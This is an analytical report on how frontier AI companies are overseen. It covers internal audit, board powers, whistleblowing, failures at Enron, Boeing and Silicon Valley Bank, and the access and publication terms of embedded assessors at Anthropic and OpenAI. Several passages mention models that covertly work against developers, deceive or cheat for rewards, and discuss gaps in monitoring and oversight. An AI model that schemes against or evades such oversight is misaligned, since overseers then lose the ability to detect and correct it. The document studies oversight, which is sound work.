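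Misconduct occurred in 9.9% of company-years. A company whose internal audit was one standard deviation better than average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have any, a fairly large difference that would lower the rate from 9.9% to 7.6%. In the published version, the relation remained after controls for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor.

Ege measured internal auditors' competence and objectivity separately and found that only competence was associated with less misconduct. Ismael and Kamel found a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where competence did more than independence to reduce adjustments that made profits look better.

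Independence may matter even if studies of formal reporting lines find little effect. Most chief audit executives already report to an audit committee or board, so researchers have little variation between companies to study. A formal reporting line also does not show whether the chief executive can quietly end an auditor's career. Independence and competence may need each other, as *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) argues and DeAngelo's formula implies.

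The best evidence on the authority of risk functions comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management. They combined the data into an index that included whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. A risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive probably has more authority.

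Banks that scored well in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The version published in 2013 also found that they had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have less exposure to extreme losses and earn more on their assets the following year.

Banks' risk-taking before the financial crisis is closer to the problem at AI companies than bribery or accounting fraud is. The risks were legal and paid well in most years, and competitors were taking them too. A risk officer had to be able to refuse profitable business because of a loss that might never come. Someone who wants to delay a model's release is in much the same position.

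But having the right committee may do little to reduce risk. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. It argues that such a committee can still be valuable, since a board may want to understand the bank's risks without wanting to reduce them. An AI company's new safety committee could likewise understand the risks well and still approve every release.

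### Why well-run companies may explain the results

None of these researchers assigned internal audit departments to companies at random, so good audit and good behaviour may have a common cause. Suppose that half of all companies are careful and half are careless, and that internal audit has no effect on misconduct. Misconduct occurs at 5% of the careful companies and 15% of the careless ones. If 80% of careful companies have good internal audit but only 20% of careless ones do, then misconduct occurs at 7% of the companies with good audit and 13% of those without. Good audit would appear to cut misconduct by almost half, even though the whole difference comes from how careful the companies are.

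Controlling for board quality removes only part of this problem. Ellul and Yerramilli went further by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a change of leadership could still have produced their result. For example, a cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year.

Strong cash flow is another possible common cause. Carcello and colleagues found that companies with stronger cash flow had larger audit budgets. Such companies also have less reason to hide bad results.

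Scandals and accounting problems can also lead companies to improve internal audit, which would make it look less useful than it is. *Changes in Internal Auditing* (2005) found that internal audit budgets and staff rose markedly at 271 mid-sized American companies around the time of the Enron and WorldCom scandals. In Malaysia, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found that better internal audit went with larger abnormal accruals. This may be because companies with messier accounts had hired better auditors.

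Ege found that companies that committed misconduct had worse internal audit at the time than similar companies did, and hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors after the misconduct came to light. This is what one would expect if weak auditing allowed the misconduct, but also if careless management caused both. Together, the studies make it likely that competent and senior internal checkers help somewhat, but the true effect could be well below 2.3 points.

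### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed internal audit for AI companies in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). His argument starts from the fact that outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In a conventional company, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

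At AI companies, the people who build a model often test it too, at least during training, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly. Internal auditors could ask why the company skipped a test, challenge a convenient interpretation of a worrying result, and sit in on meetings to see whether staff follow the company's safety rules or only complete the paperwork. They could also hear from whistleblowers, so that an engineer whose boss wants to release a dangerous model could go to someone outside the boss's control without making sensitive information public.

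Schuett calls this last job unusual for internal auditors, but 36% of the chief audit executives in the Pulse survey are responsible for an ethics or whistleblower programme.

Schuett's main example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and soon took him back. Some directors reportedly felt Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett admits it is hard to say what internal auditors would have changed. An auditor could have told the directors whether their information was accurate, but could not have kept them in office once employees and the public turned against them.

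He concedes that internal audit has three general limits. It slows things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and if internal auditors had found flaws in that work, the release might have been delayed by several more weeks or months. Senior managers can also capture the auditors through informal pressure, which is one reason he wants outside auditors as well. And the results depend on the individual auditors, few of whom know both AI and auditing.

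Ege's findings suggest that the last limit deserves the most attention, because competence was the trait associated with less misconduct. An AI company could meet its December deadline by moving a few accountants into a new department. That department would have the right reporting line but would be unlikely to understand a flawed evaluation.

Capture may also be worse at AI companies than at ordinary ones. If the company pays its internal auditors partly in fast-rising shares, as it pays its researchers, a report that delays an important release could cost them a lot of money. Paying them entirely in cash would remove that incentive, but might make it harder to hire good auditors.

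Schuett leaves open how such a department would work from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, fill in some of this by dividing the work into three levels:

- audits of a model, such as whether tests for dangerous abilities are sound, which cost the most and go out of date fastest;
- audits of the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and monitoring, for which companies can largely use ordinary security auditors;
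- audits of governance, such as who can delay a release and whether warnings reach the board, which cost the least and stay valid longest.

These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, but they are relevant to the question of size. A few good generalists could audit governance, but auditing models takes specialists, who are scarce, and has to be repeated constantly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appeared about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most of the year's releases. They favour flexible arrangements in which the company's chief audit executive brings in outside experts and gives them access as needed.

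Because governance-level audits cost relatively little, a company that wants to appear well audited also has an incentive to choose one. The auditors would then confirm that the right committees meet, but would not examine the company's tests of its models.

### Who can stop a release

Schuett found no sign in public documents that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit function, though he acknowledged that some might have one under another name. The most complete later comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, well before the accord. The institute campaigns on AI risk and grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement about superintelligence, so the grades reflect its own views to some extent. But the index also sets out the companies' published rules side by side. The table summarises those rules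 for the accord's signatories except Nvidia, which the index leaves out.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who has a stated power to overrule | Audit of safety work in the company's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one kind of case | Outside review of procedures about once a year |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | Outside audits of security controls |
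| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named | None |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named | None |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | None |

Any board can stop a release indirectly by dismissing the chief executive. The third column covers an explicit power to stop a release without a leadership crisis.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's safety policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. The chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is good enough. The officer's post gives safety a senior representative, which the bank studies suggest is worthwhile. But it is not internal audit, because the officer helps make the decisions and also oversees compliance with them. Complaints about the officer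 go to at least one board member, and employees can take other complaints to an executive who does not report to the officer.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings together staff from across the company to review evidence about a model's dangers and the safeguards against them. The group then makes a recommendation, which the leadership can reject. The index recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to do so. This would make the group much stronger, but employees would then be judging their own employer's most important decisions, and they would need protection from dismissal to do that freely.

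The Future of Life Institute could not identify which body at Google DeepMind decides on a release. An earlier version of the company's framework named several councils that might approve a response to a risk. Meta is clearer. Its Chief AI Officer is accountable for the whole AI effort and oversees both the testing and the approval of models. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who assesses the models' dangers, answers to that officer. A separate governance function at Meta periodically reviews how the company manages risk, and this is the closest that any of the five sets of rules comes to an internal check on the safety teams. Whether that function reports to the board is not stated in Meta's rules.

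xAI assigns a risk owner to each risk but names nobody who makes the final decision. Its rules add that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has revealed. That may sometimes be true, but with no named decision-maker it is hard to see who would have to justify the choice.

Alphabet and Meta are large listed companies and very probably have internal auditors for their accounts and computer systems, but neither company's AI framework gives those auditors a role in model safety. Extending an existing department's work to cover model safety would probably be quicker than building a new one, as long as the department could hire people who understand the models.

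### How independent the boards are

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest written powers at any of these companies. It receives information about safety decisions and may reverse them or require a different course. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so it is outside the business whose releases it reviews.

But the foundation's shares in the company were worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and the foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. A long halt to releases could therefore reduce the money available for its other work. Even directors who own no shares themselves may be reluctant to damage the foundation's main asset.

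Anthropic's arrangement is almost the reverse, with trustees who have no financial stake but little direct say over a release. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated public mission against profit, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust holds a special class of shares whose only important feature is the right to elect and remove some directors.

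That right grew in stages, and the Trust was to choose a majority of the board by September 2027. It reached that point early, in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now a majority. Asked whether the Trust really elects a majority, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed it, answers "Kinda". Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, which is useful experience for judging whether a product is safe enough to release. But he serves part-time while running Novartis, and Schuett says part-time directors depend on others for information.

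To stop an ordinary release, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, then either persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive or replace them with directors who would. Anthropic's policy entitles the trustees to regular briefings, but it has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before sharing their decision with the Trust and the board, and by then a release could be very close.

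The exception is when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger competitors already create. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the risk report in advance. A veto makes sense here, because a company can use that argument to justify almost anything its competitors are doing.

The Trust's own independence is also limited. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the whole arrangement. Selling shares to the public could make such a change more likely, because new shareholders may be less attached to the Trust than the early investors who accepted it.

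Google DeepMind's framework names no board committee for AI risk. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the company's framework does not mention any board power over releases. The founders of both parent companies also hold a majority of shareholder votes, so even formally independent directors need their support to stay on the board. The board committees promised in the accord would fill a formal gap at both companies, but could not change who elects the directors.

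### What is on record and what is only promised

A published rule is good evidence of what a company has told its staff to do, but weak evidence that they do it. The Trust's majority is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see that a company kept its promise. OpenAI has the formal power to reverse a release through its committee, but no reversal appears to be public. The committee may have found nothing worth reversing, executives may change their plans before it has to act, or it may be reluctant to use the power.

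Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review deliberately excludes whether the results were safe, so it would be a compliance audit. Its policy separately requires an outside reviewer to examine the substance of a risk report, but only if the report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out important information.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if a model became too dangerous, according to the index. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An internal auditor could therefore find a company compliant two years in a row even though its rules now allow something they once ruled out. The board would need to hear about changes to the rules as well as breaches of them.

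OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of wide use inside the company. The power to stop the public release would not have protected anyone from the model during that period, so such powers should also cover internal use.

The index scored whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy, and Google's score depended partly on what it told the institute privately. Criteria with no information scored zero, so the scores measure disclosure as much as protection.

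The policies do much more to encourage reports than to ensure that companies act on them. None of the five companies scored any points for measuring whether its system works or for having an outsider certify it. Anthropic scored 10 for protecting staff who report a breach of its safety policy but only 3 for how it investigates reports. OpenAI scored 6 for investigations, partly because it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

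How a company treats former employees is stronger evidence than any policy of whether staff can safely report problems. Meta has enforced an agreement that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from criticising the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute is over a memoir, not a dangerous model, but an engineer at Meta deciding whether to report a safety problem would probably pay more attention to that penalty than to the company's promise of protection.

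## Investigations of oversight that fell behind large companies

Public records rarely show whether an auditor missed a problem or kept quiet about it. Official investigators can demand emails, minutes and testimony, so they can often tell whether overseers lacked the capacity to find a problem, lacked the independence to report it, or reported it to people who did nothing. The Senate staff who studied the collapse of the energy company Enron had over a million pages of documents and interviewed 13 directors. House staff received about 600,000 pages on Boeing's 737 MAX.

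However, investigators choose cases that ended badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 large companies buy consulting from their own auditor, and 1% of companies collapse whether or not they buy it. Nine of the ten collapses would then involve an auditor that also sold consulting, and nine inquiries might blame the arrangement even though it did no harm. To see that it did no harm, investigators would have to look at the 891 companies that bought consulting and survived. Inquiries can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often similar arrangements succeed. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes an old warning look clearer than it did at the time.

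### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Less than a month earlier, it had announced that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had approved them every year.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). About $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron and helped it design partnerships that kept debts out of its accounts, billing $5.7 million for advice on two groups of them. Its auditors therefore had to judge structures that their colleagues had worked on.

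Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, denied that Enron's fees had made his firm less vigilant. In a television interview quoted by the magazine CFO, he said Enron accounted for "a fraction of 1 percent" of the fees of a $10 billion organisation. This was correct for the firm as a whole, since Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.5% of $10 billion. But *The Fall of Enron* (Healy and Palepu, 2003) puts Enron at roughly 27% of the audit fees that Andersen's Houston office earned from listed clients, and Jere Francis's figure is more than 35%. On either figure, the partners who ran the audit had much more to lose than the firm did.

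Andersen had plenty of staff at Enron. It kept a whole floor of auditors there all year, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* describes Andersen's staff carrying Enron identity cards, going to office picnics and wearing Enron golf shirts.

Andersen also recognised much of the danger. In February 1999 it gave the audit committee of Enron's board a one-page table that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. David Duncan, who led the audit, wrote on his own copy that many of them "push limits". In 1999 and 2000 Andersen's internal reviews put Enron in the firm's "maximum" risk category.

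On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, who was also running and making money from partnerships that did business with Enron. They also discussed profits that amounted to "intelligent gambling", and decided to keep the client. When Andersen met Enron's audit committee a week later, it did not pass on its analysis of how much the risky deals affected Enron's accounts. In March, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

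In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen was likely to find these problems but unlikely to report them plainly. More auditors would not have changed that. A rule against selling consulting to audit clients might have helped, as might a partner outside Houston with the power to overrule Duncan.

The directors must share the blame, because Andersen told them once or twice a year that the accounting was risky and none of them asked for a second opinion. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, however, testified that Andersen's usual expression in the briefings was "one of comfort". Both accounts could be true, since the directors could easily have ignored a warning from auditors who seemed relaxed.

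Jaedicke had relevant expertise as a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. But he rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings, and the other committee members interviewed had never done so about Enron. Enron also had financial ties to most of its outside directors. It paid one of them, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000. When a senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he replied that such auditors "would not last very long". The board committees promised in the White House accord could have the same weakness even if they meet on schedule, unless their members talk to the auditors privately and often.

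Andersen missed at least one important fault. In 1997 Enron set up a partnership called Chewco, which it could leave out of its accounts only if independent investors had at least 3% of the partnership's capital at risk. That was $11.49 million out of $383 million. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner’s Amended Complaint*, which accuses seven Andersen accountants of misconduct, says reserve accounts protected about $6.6 million of this, leaving at most $4.9 million, or 1.3% of the capital, at risk. Correcting the treatment of Chewco and a related partnership, JEDI, cut Enron's profits by $405 million over four years and added at least $561 million to its reported debt in each year.

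Andersen said that Enron had misled its accountants, and Fastow certainly misled the board about who controlled Chewco. But the money for the reserves came from JEDI, whose accounts Andersen also audited, so a more persistent auditor might have traced it. Extra hours of auditing would have been most useful here, although Andersen had a floor of staff in Enron's building and could presumably have found the time.

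Andersen's Houston office may have been lenient with other clients too. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* finds that Andersen's clients in the city were slower to let bad news reduce their reported profits than Houston clients of other large accounting firms. Companies with aggressive accounting may have sought out Andersen, so the comparison does not prove that the office caused the delay. But it suggests that limiting the office's dependence on any one client would have addressed only part of the problem.

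### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, had certified the model as safe in March 2017. Boeing employees had done much of the work behind that certification.

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to people outside the agency. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a manufacturer, who reported to the FAA. Under the newer one, called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a unit within the company, and the company selects and manages its members. These members check parts of a design against the FAA's rules and approve them on its behalf. The FAA decides which parts to review itself and supervises the unit. During the MAX programme,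 the head of Boeing's unit was also the company's vice president for safety, security and compliance.

The unit had about 1,500 Boeing employees, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 employees. That ratio is more generous than METR's at Anthropic, but the FAA's staff also oversaw several aircraft programmes, and approving a flight-control system takes specialists.

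The FAA's lack of expertise mattered most for MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in some conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a false reading set it off repeatedly. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. This was a failure of capacity, because more FAA engineers with the right background might well have asked what would happen if the sensor failed.

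Boeing also did not tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those employees had the technical knowledge that the FAA lacked, but their careers depended on the company they were checking, and doubling their number would have done little about this conflict of interest.

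The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributes it to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's other main findings. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and another inquiry was less critical of the regulator. Experts consistently told a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary that the MAX would not have been safer if Boeing had applied to certify it as a new aircraft instead of as a modified version of a model from 1967.

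A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the modified version did not have to meet many of the safety rules introduced since 1967. The House staff add that reviewing only the changes led Boeing's designers to treat MCAS as a small separate addition, without properly considering its effect on the pilots and the rest of the aircraft. The special committee also wanted future reviews to consider how several changes work together, so the two inquiries are closer on this point than they seem. A larger FAA team could have made the same mistake if it had examined only the changes.

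Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House staff took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since an aircraft type that complied with them had crashed twice. A compliance audit of an AI company could fail in the same way if nobody checks whether the company's rules cover the danger.

The FAA also failed to act forcefully on faults it had found. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing, mostly for failing to correct known problems, stop them recurring or report them promptly. It settled them for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations, so the initial payment was about 0.015% of them.

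A much more serious delay came after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already issued instructions to pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. By then the FAA had the analysis and the legal power to ground the aircraft, so extra staff would have helped only if they had persuaded its leaders to use that power.

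### Silicon Valley Bank's growth and its supervisors

Of these cases, Silicon Valley Bank's speed of growth is the closest to that of a frontier AI company. Its parent company's assets rose from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 frightened customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next morning.

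The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led a review published that April. In its summary, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, but it also described two failures of its own. Its supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew larger and more complex. When they did identify vulnerabilities, they did not do enough to get the bank to fix them.

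Staffing probably contributed to the first failure. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to cover. A small team supervised the bank as a regional bank until 2021, when its growth moved it to the group for larger banks, which had stricter standards and needed time to get to know it. More staff during that move could have spotted the problems sooner.

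But the supervisors already knew of many problems at the bank. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022 the supervisors began preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, to get the bank to correct some of its weaknesses. They spent more than seven months on it and had not finished when the bank collapsed. More staff might have sped up the paperwork, but they would not have removed the habit of collecting more evidence before taking a step that the bank would dislike.

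In his review, Barr attributes some of that habit to policy. The Californian broadcaster KQED reports that changes adopted in 2019 exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and that a shift towards less assertive supervision let the bank's problems worsen. Barr had a reason to favour this explanation, because he had replaced the official who oversaw the changes. The effect of a changed culture is also hard to measure. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a blog post by the banking lawyer bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review and also "the most nebulous".

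According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concludes that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. The same caution should apply to staffing, because no one can test whether having twice as many supervisors in 2022 would have changed the outcome.

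Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, faster than the bank's assets grew. An assessor that waits for a company to reach a certain size before expanding its own team will be behind from the start. It would be safer to base the team's size on how large the company expects to be in a year, and to agree in advance how long a serious finding may stay open before it goes to the board or a regulator.

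### What examiners inside banks can do

When Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors inside banks, he was referring to resident examiners, government employees who work full-time in the offices of the largest American banks. Most work for the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They read the bank's internal risk reports and meet its managers regularly. During the year, they also examine particular businesses, such as mortgages or trading, more closely, with help from specialists based elsewhere.

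OCC examiners get their power from the law. A bank must let them see its records, and they may question its officers under oath. If they find a weakness, they can require the bank to correct it by a deadline. If the bank doesn't, the agency can lower its confidential rating, which may prevent it from buying other banks. The agency can also issue a binding order, impose fines or remove executives. Bank managers know the agency has these powers, even though an individual examiner cannot use them alone.

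The bank also cannot decide whether the examiners stay. Banks pay fees that fund the OCC, but a bank cannot withhold its fee over a finding it dislikes. Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving government before taking a job at a bank they recently examined. The main disadvantage for the public is that most findings remain confidential, and outsiders may learn of them only after a bank has failed.

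In 2012, about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to press reports at the time. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 2,400 for each examiner. METR's six-person team at Anthropic is nearly three times as large relative to the company's size, so the banking precedent gives little support to the view that six people must be too few.

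Those 110 examiners still missed one of the biggest trading losses of the period, when traders at JPMorgan's chief investment office in London lost more than $6 billion in 2012. No examiners had been stationed in that office or its New York counterpart. A few more examiners there would have helped, but the agencies could have moved some of the 110, so their larger mistake was misjudging where the risk was.

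Working inside a bank can also make examiners less willing to challenge it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. He found its staff too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. One person told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on a few interviews, so his report cannot show how common this was. It does show that public salaries and strong legal powers are not always enough to keep examiners independent. Embedded AI assessors have fewer protections, since Anthropic could withdraw METR's access but a bank cannot legally tell its examiners to leave.

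## What outside assessors have been able to do inside AI companies

Amodei made his comparison with bank supervisors in a September 2026 essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the models it released. In a passage Gyges quotes, Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

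The agreements that followed differ a good deal in how much the assessors can see and in how much of it they can publish.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets assessors see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. METR's six-person team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

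OpenAI divided its programme among four assessors, who, depending on the job, get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The table compares the arrangements, using Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the company statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines | What the assessor can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Internal tools and systems, nearly on the terms of Anthropic's own risk team |
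| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, plus researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results) | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
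| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |

OpenAI's agreements are narrower, but METR still sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments within the one training run it assesses. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, which is more useful than confirming those they found.

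Amodei promised assessors ongoing access, whereas Transluce has a six-week pilot at OpenAI starting in early December and Apollo has four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding on the fuller assessment at about the time it reads the pilot's results, which gives Transluce a reason to word any criticism gently.

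The terms Transluce lists give it a way to raise complaints but don't guarantee that it can finish the work. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, which is useful because the committee can reverse the company's safety decisions. But OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request for more access and must approve the people Transluce sends.

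Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic says assessors should not own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### What assessors can publish

In METR's first large assessment at Anthropic, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so this right could in principle cover all the evidence. However, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR can also disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

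Apollo has similar protections at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain limits on what it can publish "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then tell that evidence is missing, although they still cannot judge that evidence.

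Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If they don't, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to give it, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

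This rule is reasonable in that an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, and a formal confirmation commits the company to an answer. But it also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in people's memories. So Chiodo's advice that auditors mainly need access to people is harder to follow at OpenAI than a list of available researchers would suggest.

Transluce has a stricter limit. It can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about such models. Apollo has argued that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, so this restriction could keep the most important findings from the public. The Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to act on the findings, will still receive the complete report.

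### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Altman promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but in November it accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access".

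Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which may well be true, but did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise and hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

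"Employee-level" is a vague standard, because a recruiter and a researcher at the same company can see very different things. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk team is more definite. The practical test is whether an assessor can follow up an odd finding without asking permission. An OpenAI researcher who sees a strange result can often look at the training data the same afternoon. Transluce would have to request anything outside its agreed access, and could lose a noticeable part of its six weeks waiting for OpenAI to answer.

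OpenAI has good reason to start cautiously, because assessors with broad access become a target for anyone who wants a company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Anthropic faces the same risk and has still given METR broader access, on equipment that Anthropic provides. The risk is a better reason to make assessors work on company machines than to limit what they can see there.

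OpenAI deserves some credit for letting assessors describe the restrictions. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI turns down most requests, readers will know by early 2027, and the result will be hard to describe as employee-level access.

### METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

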